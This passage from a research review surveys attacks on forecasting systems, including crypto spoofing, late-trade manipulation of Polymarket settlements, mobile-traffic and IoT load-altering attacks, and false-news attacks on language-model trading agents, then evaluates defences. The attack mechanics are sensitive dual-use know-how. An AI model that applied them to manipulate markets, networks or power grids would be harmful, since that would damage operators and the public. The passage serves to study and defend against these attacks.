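A spoofer also risks having the false order filled. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) analyses a spoofer who wants to sell a small amount of a cryptocurrency and posts a large false buy order to push up the price. Suppose the false order raises the chance of selling at the price the spoofer wants from 30% to 50%, and that this price is worth $10 more than selling immediately. The average gain is $2. If there is a 1% chance that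 someone fills the false order, and getting rid of the unwanted coins would cost $300, the average loss from this risk is $3, so spoofing loses $1 on average.

To estimate these chances, they trained a small neural network to forecast the price of bitcoin and ether one second ahead from the flow of orders on the Coinbase exchange. Adding a hypothetical buy order to its input raised the forecast, most of all for orders of $50,000 or more placed within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price. A spoofer has to place the order close enough to that price to affect the forecast but far enough away that nobody fills it. Bitcoin orders also shifted the forecast for ether, while ether orders had a less consistent effect on the forecast for bitcoin. These results average only ten cases for each combination of size and distance, and they describe the network's response, not the market's. By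 their calculation, 31% of the large orders they examined could have spoofed the market, though the traders who placed them may not have intended to.

An algorithm may find a way to manipulate a market without the attacker having to design it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by trial and selection, discovered pump-and-dump in an artificial market. It bought to drive the price up, then sold after other traders, programmed to follow trends, had also bought.

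Some newer papers study attacks on trading systems built on language models, but most of these attacks feed the systems false text. In *TradeTrap* (2025), the attacker replaces news and social media posts with invented stories while the price data stay the same. The attacks in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) also change only the input, and the researchers tested them on replayed data, so the misled systems' trades couldn't move prices.

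### Moving a price after the forecast

Traders have also moved a real price to make other people's forecasts wrong. In February 2026, Polymarket began offering bets on whether bitcoin would rise or fall over a five-minute period. The odds just before a bet ends amount to a forecast of the result. Someone who has bet on a rise can buy bitcoin in the last few seconds, push up the price and win.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs that traders did this. After the bets began, net buying or selling of bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. They classed the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. A side with odds of at least 90% normally lost 1% of the time, but 34% of the time when heavy late trading went against it.

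Late trading can also reflect real news, and prices reversed only about a quarter of their move in the next ten seconds when the odds were near even, and a tenth otherwise. The strongest evidence comes from August, when Polymarket started settling the bets on the average price over the last 60 seconds. This cut the effect of a push in the last ten seconds to a sixth of what it had been. The bursts of late trading largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer changed who won.

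Dai and colleagues estimate that 821 accounts made $8.2 million from the manipulated periods in about two months. They identified these accounts by their profits, so some may belong to traders who were lucky. The same problem affects another of their comparisons, in which 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Accounts picked for their past profits would tend to do worse later even if the rules stayed the same.

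This environment attack makes a forecast wrong without changing the forecast itself, as heating the greenhouse does after the grower has made a forecast. Traders can also change the odds directly by placing bets, but *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that other traders will partly reverse the change if they think the new odds are wrong.

### Adding and removing mobile traffic

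Mobile operators forecast how much capacity each part of their network will need. A shortage can breach their service agreements with customers, while spare capacity only wastes money. Forecasting models for this task therefore predict slightly more capacity than the expected traffic requires. Miermont and colleagues attacked a model that uses the last six measurements to set the capacity for the next interval.

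The cost function measures traffic and capacity as fractions of peak traffic. The cost is slightly above 1 for any capacity shortage. It falls to zero as spare capacity rises to 0.1, then rises by the amount of any further excess.

At each interval, the attacker can add a fixed amount of traffic, remove the same amount or do nothing. Choosing takes four steps:

1. Estimate the traffic in the next interval.
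2. Query the forecaster, or a substitute for it, with each of the three options.
3. Use the estimate to calculate how much each resulting forecast would cost the operator.
4. Carry out the most expensive option.

Suppose current traffic is 0.30, the attacker expects 0.32 next, and the forecaster adds 0.10 to the latest measurement. If the attacker does nothing, the capacity will be 0.40, which leaves 0.08 to spare and gives a cost of 0.2. Adding 0.10 of traffic raises the capacity to 0.50 and lowers the cost to 0.08. Removing 0.10 lowers the capacity to 0.30, which is too little, and raises the cost to 1.002. The attacker therefore removes traffic, since that gives the highest cost. But if traffic then falls to 0.20 instead of rising to 0.32, a capacity of 0.30 is exactly what the operator needs.

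An attacker can add traffic by sending data from devices on the network. Removing traffic is harder, because the attacker can only switch off devices that they control and that were already sending data. To be able to remove a tenth of peak traffic, they would have to keep generating that much in normal times. The recorded traffic used in the tests includes none from such devices, so the experiment removes traffic by deleting part of what other customers used.

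Miermont and colleagues used ten-minute data from 25 cells in central Milan, recorded in 2013, and hourly data from 30 base stations, released by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 2024. They imitated more and less accurate estimates of future traffic by adding random errors to the true values, rather than building a model to make the estimates. For the more accurate estimates, the table shows the effect of changing traffic by 10% of its peak.

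| | Milan, no attack | Milan, attack | ITU, no attack | ITU, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Intervals with a shortage | 2.9% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 4.4% |

The cost rises 2.38-fold for Milan and 1.8-fold for the ITU data. The researchers call the Milan figure an increase in relative error. The attack changed the forecasts by similar amounts, 21% for Milan and 17% for the ITU data, but more of the Milan forecasts were only just above the actual traffic, so a small drop was enough to cause a shortage.

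### Does the attacker's traffic count as demand?

The network also has to carry the attacker's traffic, but the researchers appear to have scored the forecasts against the recorded traffic alone, because they never mention adding the attacker's traffic to demand. Leaving it out doesn't matter if the attack ends before the next interval, as it does in their test of later forecasts, but it can make a large difference if the attack continues.

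In the example, removing traffic lowered the capacity to 0.30. If the attacker's devices come back on, traffic returns to 0.32 and there is a shortage of 0.02, as the recorded data would suggest. If the devices stay off, traffic is only 0.22 and there is no shortage. If the attacker switches to adding 0.10, traffic is 0.42 and the shortage is 0.12, six times as large. The published score would be the same in all three cases.

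### Later forecasts and retraining

The first forecast after the attack stopped was the worst, and the second was still noticeably worse than normal. The effect then faded as the altered measurements left the model's input window. The attacker had chosen each change only for its effect on the next forecast, so an attacker who planned further ahead might have spread the damage more evenly.

Miermont and colleagues also retrained the forecasters on only data from the attack, then tested them on clean Milan data. The table shows how much the average cost rose compared with training on clean data.

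| Size of change (share of peak) | Random direction | Less accurate estimates | More accurate estimates | True future values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10% | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| 20% | +0.25 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The attacks that did the most immediate damage caused the least harm when the forecaster was retrained on the attacked data. The researchers suggest that well-chosen changes follow a regular pattern, which the forecaster can learn without getting worse at forecasting clean data, while random changes act as noise. An attacker who wants lasting harm might therefore do better by adding and removing traffic at random. The test didn't include retraining on a mix of attacked and clean data, which a real operator would probably use.

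Each forecaster in these tests used data from only one cell. Other forecasters combine data from many base stations, so traffic in one place can affect forecasts for another. *Spotting Deep Neural Network Vulnerabilities in Mobile Traffic Forecasting* presents a tool that finds which base stations influence such a forecaster most. The tool could help an operator decide which stations to monitor, or help an attacker with access to the model decide where to send traffic.

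### Switching many appliances at once

Internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers use a lot of power, and someone who hijacks enough of them can change a region's electricity demand. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), an early study of such attacks, showed how they could disrupt a power grid.

A grid has to keep supply and demand constantly in balance. If demand suddenly jumps, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. A large enough drop makes generators disconnect automatically, which can cause a blackout. A smaller jump can still overload power lines, because the generators that respond may be far from the extra demand. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) shows how to run generators so that no line overloads. On a standard model of the New England grid, protecting against an attacker who could change demand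 by 8% added 2% to 6% to operating costs, depending on the method.

In some versions, the attacker responds to the grid as Chen and Zhu's attacker responds to the greenhouse. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Adhikari and Maple, 2020) distinguishes a single jump in demand from an attack that keeps adjusting demand in response to the grid's frequency. The second kind adds demand when the frequency is low and removes it when the frequency is high, which works against the grid's controls. The attacker can measure the frequency with an inexpensive sensor plugged into an ordinary socket.

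Researchers disagree about how much damage these attacks could do. *MaDIoT 2.0* notes that earlier studies had found existing protections sufficient to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that an attacker who knew the state of the grid could choose more effective times and places to attack. All of this work concerns grid stability. It suggests that outsiders could change demand, but it doesn't address whether they could steer a demand forecaster.

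Manipulating a forecast would require a different attack, one that sustains the extra demand. Suppose an operator's forecast for 6 to 7 p.m. tomorrow rises by 0.6 megawatts for every extra megawatt of average demand in the same hour today. Adding 50 megawatts for the whole hour would raise the forecast by 30 megawatts. If the increase lasted only one minute, which might be enough to disturb a small grid, it would raise the hourly average by only 0.83 megawatts and the forecast by 0.5. To add 50 megawatts for the whole hour, the attacker would need to run about 25,000 two-kilowatt heaters, and many owners might notice.

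*MaMIoT* describes an attack for profit that is closer to forecasting. SecurityWeek explains that in most electricity markets, companies buy power a day ahead, then use a second market to cover the difference between those purchases and actual demand. An attacker who switches on thousands of appliances knows that demand will be higher than others expect and can trade on the resulting price change. As with the bitcoin bets, the attacker profits by making other people's forecasts wrong after they have acted on them. The researchers simulated the attack with data from New York and California but did not try it on a real market, according to Dark Reading's *Energy Market Manipulation with High-Wattage IoT Botnets*.

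Studies that attack demand forecasters tend to falsify the forecasters' other inputs, as in the Swiss experiment with false temperatures. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who alters weather data to spoil the forecasts that operators use when restoring power after an outage.

### Cars and phones on the road

A self-driving car has to forecast where nearby cars will be in a few seconds, and the driver of a nearby car can influence that forecast by steering. Suppose the model forecasts that any sideways drift will continue at the same speed. If a driver drifts 0.3 metres towards the next lane in one second, the model predicts another 0.9 metres over the next three seconds. The self-driving car may brake in response to this forecast, even though the other driver then steers back.

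The measured positions are accurate throughout, so this is an environment attack. The attacker also controls the outcome, because they can decide after the forecast whether to change lanes. An input attack could shift each recorded position separately, but here the attacker has to drive a real car, which can't jump sideways and might crash.

Forecasts for a whole road are harder to influence this way because they depend on many cars. To reproduce Liu, Liu and Jiang's false sensor readings on the road, an attacker would have to change the speed of traffic at each affected sensor.

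A map that estimates traffic from phones is easier to mislead. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones along a street in Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. The phones were moving slowly, but there were hardly any cars. If the state being measured is the movement of cars, this was a measurement attack, like holding a hairdryer to a thermometer. It changed an estimate of current traffic and didn't test a forecasting model.

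False data like this can still change real traffic. Suppose 2,000 cars an hour choose between two roads. With n cars an hour, road A takes 10 + n/100 minutes and road B takes 15 + n/100. If 1,250 drivers take A and 750 take B, both trips last 22.5 minutes. A cart of phones then makes the map show road A as five minutes slower, and 250 drivers switch to B. Road A now takes 20 minutes and road B takes 25. The forecast of 22.5 minutes for road B is now too low, although the attacker falsified only the data for road A.

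A performative forecast, which changes its own outcome, can also turn out wrong without any attack. If real roadworks add five minutes to road A, the map correctly estimates 27.5 minutes at current traffic levels. When 250 drivers see this estimate and take road B instead, the trip on A takes only 25 minutes. Someone looking for attacks might mistake this 2.5-minute error for tampering.

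## Which defences work against which attack

A defence that makes a forecaster ignore false traffic data can also make it miss a real jam.

### Training on altered windows

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the forecaster while fitting it, so that it learns to predict the true future from altered data. The objective is to

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of loss(forecast from window + δ, true future) ]

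Here θ stands for the forecaster's parameters, and a budget limits δ. The software alternates between computing an attack on the current forecaster and adjusting the parameters to reduce the resulting error. Because training uses past data, the defender knows the values that followed each input, whereas a live attacker has to guess them.

For a linear model that forecasts one step ahead, the maximum has a formula. If e is the error on the true window, ε is the cap on each change and c₁ to cₚ are the coefficients, the worst squared error is

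(|e| + ε·(|c₁| + … + |cₚ|))²

Training therefore favours smaller coefficients, which make the forecaster respond less to its readings. Suppose this changes the grower's rule in the greenhouse from 0.9 + 0.6·x to 1.4 + 0.3·x. The error falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when a false reading of 3 arrives while the true temperature stays at 2, but it rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when a heater really holds the greenhouse at 3. The new rule still makes the forecast harder to steer, since an attacker who wants a forecast of 2.7 now has to warm the greenhouse to 4.33 degrees instead of 3.

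Krishan and colleagues used a simpler version of adversarial training, in which they altered windows with FGSM and BIM, added them to the training data and retrained their models. They report that this cut the error by up to 72.41% for household electricity and 94.81% for hard disks. Both figures match what we get if we compare the original model's average error under BIM with the retrained model's error on clean data. If we use the retrained model's error on attacked data instead, the reduction for electricity is 67%, and the hard-disk figure barely changes.

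Retraining on windows altered with BIM raised the error on clean electricity data by about 5%, from 0.0764 to 0.0802. On clean hard-disk data it lowered the error from 0.0715 to 0.0129, which means that much of the gain on that dataset came from a model that was better even without an attack. Krishan and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attacks against the retrained models, as an attacker with access to those models would.

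Another defence alters the gradients in each layer of the network during training. On the hard-disk data, the FGSM version of this defence left an error of at least 0.142, higher than the 0.124 that the smallest FGSM attack caused with no defence.

Liu, Park and colleagues trained a forecaster against their probabilistic attack, which changes the forecast for one series by altering others. The simulated attacker learns to maximise the squared error, and the forecaster learns to give the true future a high probability despite the edits. The table compares this min-max training with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input. Each cell gives the weighted quantile loss without an attack, then with an attack on about five series.

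| Dataset | No defence | Smoothing | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.291, 0.914 | 0.224, 0.928 | 0.234, 0.527 |
| Traffic | 0.228, 0.272 | 0.153, 0.300 | 0.184, 0.188 |
| Taxi | 1.212, 1.912 | 1.224, 1.886 | 1.048, 1.690 |
| Wikipedia | 0.175, 0.534 | 0.083, 0.171 | 0.238, 0.130 |

Min-max training gave the lowest loss under attack on all four datasets, though it raised the loss without an attack by 36% on Wikipedia. The test conditions somewhat favoured min-max training, because the attacker simulated during training altered about five series, as the test attack did. When the test attack altered only one electricity series, the loss was 0.436 with no defence, 0.494 with min-max training and 0.594 with smoothing.

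Whether a defence helps can also depend on the error measure. Under the deterministic attack on five electricity series, min-max training lowered the quantile loss from 0.577 to 0.527 but raised the average percentage error from 75% to 96%. An operator who uses only the average forecast would have been better off without min-max training.

### Averaging over noise

To smooth a forecast, the software adds random noise to the window many times, runs the forecaster on each noisy copy and combines the results. An edit δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, and only the part that doesn't overlap can change the result. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the probability of any forecast outcome can change by at most

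2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ is 1 and an attacker changes one reading by 1, the probability of a forecast above 2.7 can change by at most 38 percentage points.

Even with this guarantee, an attack can move the average forecast as much as it would without the noise. In the greenhouse, the noise averages out, so a reading that is 1 degree too high still raises the average forecast by 0.6. The guarantee holds because the noise also spreads the forecast out, so a shift of 0.6 changes each probability by less. This spread makes the forecast less precise for the grower.

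Liu, Park and colleagues prove a looser bound for d series: a probability can change by at most √d·‖δ‖/σ. With their ten series and σ = 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 once ‖δ‖ passes 0.032, and it is then uninformative because no probability can change by more than 1. Their attacker could change a single reading by half the largest value in the record, so the guarantee offers no real protection against the attacks they tested. Their experiments also used noise proportional to each reading, whereas the proof assumes the same noise level throughout.

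Smoothing helped on the Wikipedia data but did little or nothing on the other datasets once the attacker altered five series. The smoothed forecasters had also trained on noisy data, and Liu, Park and colleagues tested that training without the averaging used in smoothing. Under the deterministic attack on the electricity data, the loss was almost the same with averaging (0.556) as without it (0.555), so most of the benefit in that test seems to come from the training.

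Robustness guarantees are less developed for numerical predictions than for classifiers. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, describe smoothing for regression as under-explored. Their method uses the model's gradients to tighten the bound, but they demonstrate it on rotated images of digits, not on time series.

Even a tight bound would help little against an environment attack. Suppose a factory adds 10 megawatts of demand for eight hours a night, and the forecaster reads the last four days. The factory changes 32 hourly readings, so ‖δ‖ is about 57 megawatts. With σ = 10, the bound allows any probability to change by up to 99.5 percentage points, although no reading moved by more than one standard deviation of the noise. More noise would tighten the bound, but the extra demand is real, and a forecast that hardly responds to it will be too low.

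A certificate also doesn't show whether an attack has already happened. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that, with classifiers, an altered input can receive a certificate just as a clean one can. If an intruder has already changed the greenhouse reading from 2 to 3, smoothing can at best guarantee that the forecast is stable for readings close to 3. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to search for weak points, so they recommend showing them only to trusted users.

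Another defence keeps several versions of the forecaster, so that an attacker's gradients don't exactly match the version in use. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) create versions by altering randomly chosen blocks of a Transformer. They report robustness comparable to that of earlier defences of this kind, with a similar amount of computation. Training several models takes more computation than training one, and if an attacker heated a greenhouse, all of them would receive the same true readings.

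These defences don't repair a model that has already learned from poisoned data. TimeGuard can defend against backdoors by selecting which windows to train on, and on weather data it also made normal forecasts about 3% more accurate. But it relies on the link that the attacker plants between a trigger and a target pattern, and three months of extra factory demand contain no such link.

### Looking for attacks in the record

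An operator can use the forecasts themselves as a simple alarm, comparing each new reading with the forecasts made for it earlier and investigating when the difference, or residual, is too large. A detector can also check the input window itself. For example, an autoencoder compresses each window to a few numbers and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the window is unlike those it was trained on.

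Anand and Pappas tested two attack detectors, a residual test and an autoencoder, on an electricity customer's data. Their forecasters had also gone through adversarial training, and the attacker stopped just short of setting off the alarm. The mean absolute error was about 46 kilowatts without an attack. Undetected attacks raised it to 108 kilowatts with the residual test and 225 with the autoencoder.

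They nevertheless conclude that the autoencoder gives more protection, because the attacker caused less error per unit of change to the input. That comparison fits poorly with their argument that attackers care about detection, not the size of their edits. The residual test did much better at limiting total error. It also gave only two or three false alarms a year, while the autoencoder gave four or five a month.

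On three other datasets, adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 3% to 16%. The largest reduction was on river-flow data, where the error without an attack fell by 31%. On that dataset, the attack increased the error by 1.4 before training and by 2.8 after it.

Detectors have more trouble when attacks are rare. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues used a detector that examines how a window's neighbours are arranged in the network's internal representation. Its F1 score was between 0.018 and 0.266 against their selective attack, and between 0.244 and 0.596 against the non-selective baseline. If an attacker alters a tenth of the steps, a detector that flags every step scores 0.18, so many of the scores against the selective attack are little better than that.

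An attacker can also stay close to the normal behaviour of the series. Holding the greenhouse at 2.25 degrees, where the forecast is exactly right, causes an initial residual of 0.15, compared with the usual 0.1, and none afterwards. An autoencoder is also unlikely to detect the attack if the greenhouse has often been at 2.25 degrees. A larger or more sudden push would set off an alarm, but the grower would still not know whether to look for a heater or a false thermometer, because both can leave the same record.

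### Checking a reading against another source

With two thermometers, the grower can subtract one reading from the other:

z₁ − z₂ = (x + a₁) − (x + a₂) = a₁ − a₂

Subtracting one thermometer's reading from the other's cancels out the true temperature x, leaving only the difference between the two instruments' errors. If someone makes the first thermometer read 1 degree too high, the difference is 1 degree at any true temperature. If someone heats the whole greenhouse, both readings rise equally and the difference stays at zero.

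The second thermometer has to be close enough to measure the same conditions but far enough that one hairdryer can't warm both. Two data feeds from one weather station count as a single source. An attacker who reaches both instruments can add the same error to each, which leaves the difference between their readings at zero.

Checking every value may cost too much. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, worked out which one to check. The defender announces in advance which day's price he will verify. The attacker, who knows this choice and the forecasting model, then chooses her edits to the other days. The defender knows the limits on her edits but not which forecast she wants.

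Bob doesn't know the attacker's target, so he prepares for the edit that would move his forecasts furthest. Alfeld and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to preparing for every possible target, because the worst attacker is one whose target is the forecast that hurts Bob most. If his forecaster is linear and the sum of squared edits is limited, he can find the worst edit from a singular value, as Anand and Pappas do, and repeat the calculation for each day he might check.

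In their example, Bob forecasts two prices from Wednesday's and Thursday's:

Friday = −1.0·W + 1.5·T

Saturday = −1.5·W + 1.25·T

Alice's squared edits can add up to at most 1. If Bob checks Wednesday, she can still change Thursday by 1, which moves his forecasts by 1.5 and 1.25 and gives a squared loss of about 3.8. If he checks Thursday, the worst loss is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so Thursday is the better day to check. With no check, she could cause a loss of 6.9.

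They then fitted five-lag models to ten futures markets and calculated the worst loss over seven forecasts. Checking the best day reduced that loss by 78% for the Russian rouble, the smallest reduction, and by more than 97% for silver, the largest. Because the losses are squared, the largest possible movement in the forecasts fell by less, about 53% to 83%.

The best day to check was the most recent one in all ten markets, but that isn't a general rule. Across 10,000 random models, the most recent day was best in 49% and the day with the largest coefficient was best in 55%. In 24% of the models, neither was best.

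A trader who forecasts daily and always checks the latest price gets more protection than these figures suggest. After five days, that trader has verified every price in the window and can undo any later edit by keeping a secure copy. Verification does not stop an attacker who moved the actual market price, because the exchange will confirm that price.

Bob can use the same calculation to work out how much a legal or technical limit on Alice would reduce his loss. A limit that halves the size of the edits she can make cuts his worst squared loss to a quarter. Knowing her motive can also change which day he should check. If she gains only from Saturday's forecast, Bob should check Wednesday, because it has the larger weight in that forecast.

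### Estimating who is pushing

The grower knows that the greenhouse follows x(t+1) = 1 + 0.5·x(t) when nobody interferes, and can calculate the unexplained heat in each hour:

u(t) = x(t+1) − 1 − 0.5·x(t)

A steady temperature of 3 gives u = 0.5 every hour. This estimate relies on accurate thermometer readings, since a false reading would also be mistaken for heat.

Lakshminarayana, Sthapit and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids*, apply this idea to hijacked appliances. They assume that the operator has secure instruments measuring the grid's frequency and phase about 50 times a second. From the grid's equations, the operator calculates how much of the demand at each location remains unexplained, and fits

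unexplained demand = ε − K₁·ω₁ − K₂·ω₂ − …

Each ω is the frequency deviation at one generator, ε is a one-off jump in demand, and each K measures how strongly demand responds to a deviation. Many combinations of ε and K values may fit the data about equally well, so sparse regression penalises their sizes, which favours an explanation with few attacked locations.

In simulations of the New England grid with 290 possible values of K, sparse regression estimated the attacker's K to within about 4% from roughly 15 seconds of data and took 5 seconds to compute. A neural network that also used the grid's equations had an error of about 8% and took over an hour to train from scratch. When the frequency oscillated slowly, the neural network failed to find the attack, but sparse regression still worked with 30 to 45 seconds of data.

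A positive K is good evidence of an attack, because ordinary customers don't switch on more appliances whenever the frequency drops. A one-off jump in demand, ε, is much harder to interpret. Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest raising an alert when ε exceeds normal changes in demand, but an attacker who wants to steer tomorrow's forecast can stay below that threshold.

The method also requires a figure for everyone else's electricity use. The simulation supplies this figure, but a real operator would have to estimate it. If the operator took this estimate from the demand forecaster under attack, the factory's night-time demand would look unexplained at first, then become part of the forecast and disappear from the estimate of ε.

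### Making manipulation expensive or useless

A defender who can't detect an environment attack may still be able to make it unprofitable. In the greenhouse, an attacker who considers only the next forecast adds 0.36/(0.36 + λ) degrees, where λ is the penalty on the attacker's effort. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the added temperature from 0.78 to 0.26 degrees and the resulting rise in the forecast from 0.47 to 0.16. A network could raise the penalty by charging for sudden demand, and an exchange could do so by charging for cancelled orders, but honest customers would pay these charges too.

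Knowing who gains from a particular forecast therefore helps the defender, who can run Chen and Zhu's optimal-control calculation from each person's point of view and compare the cost of the cheapest attack with the likely profit. This requires assumptions about what those people can do and what they want, but it identifies which decisions need protection.

If a grid operator responded gradually to its forecast instead of acting at a threshold, it would remove one reward for manipulating the forecast, whether the attacker ran extra machines, falsified a meter or edited a database. Suppose a factory owner spends $5,000 to run machines that use 50 extra megawatts for an hour, at $100 per megawatt-hour, and this raises the operator's forecast for one hour of the next day by 30 megawatts. If the operator can resell the surplus at a loss of $10 per megawatt-hour, it loses only $300. But if the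 forecast crosses a threshold that makes the operator pay $20,000 to start a reserve generator, the generator's owner has a reason to pay for the attack.

Rules can also limit how much a single manipulation affects a decision. Polymarket's switch to a 60-second average price greatly reduced the effect of a burst of trading in the last ten seconds. Power grids automatically cut off some customers when the frequency falls too far. According to earlier work cited by Lakshminarayana and colleagues, this can prevent a large blackout after an attack that manipulates electricity demand, though the grid may still split into parts.

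### Defences by point of attack

In the table, E marks a judgement that rests on experiments, simulations or market data, and A marks one that rests on argument.

| Defence | Environment | Measurement | Input window | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Harder to steer, but may miss real changes (A) | Helps if false readings resemble the training edits (A) | Usually reduces error, with exceptions (E) | Doesn't remove poison (A) |
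| Randomised smoothing | Little use against large, real changes (A) | Guarantee covers only small errors (A) | Mixed results (E) | Doesn't remove poison (A) |
| Several versions of the model | None, as all read the same true data (A) | May weaken gradient attacks (A) | Some protection against gradient attacks (E) | None if all learn from the same poison (A) |
| Residual and unusual-input alarms | Can reveal a sudden push, but not its cause (A) | Miss gradual changes (A) | Limit attacks, but miss harmful ones (E) | Can flag periods to review (A) |
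| Selecting training windows (TimeGuard) | None during forecasting (A) | None during forecasting (A) | None without a backdoor (A) | Weakens backdoors, less so on some data (E) |
| Independent measurement | None, as honest sensors agree (A) | Exposes a false reading if the other source is honest (A) | Large cut in calculated worst-case loss (E) | Can correct values before training (A) |
| Estimating unexplained inputs | Locates simulated attacks on a grid (E) | May mistake a false reading for a push (A) | None if the edit affects only the forecaster's copy (A) | Can flag manipulated periods (A) |
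| Limits and prices on influence | Less late trading after a rule change (E) | Little effect on tampering (A) | Little effect on intruders (A) | Reduces poisoning through real activity (A) |
| Decisions that tolerate errors | Simulated grids withstand some demand attacks (E) | Limits the harm (A) | Limits the harm (A) | Limits the harm while the model is wrong (A) |
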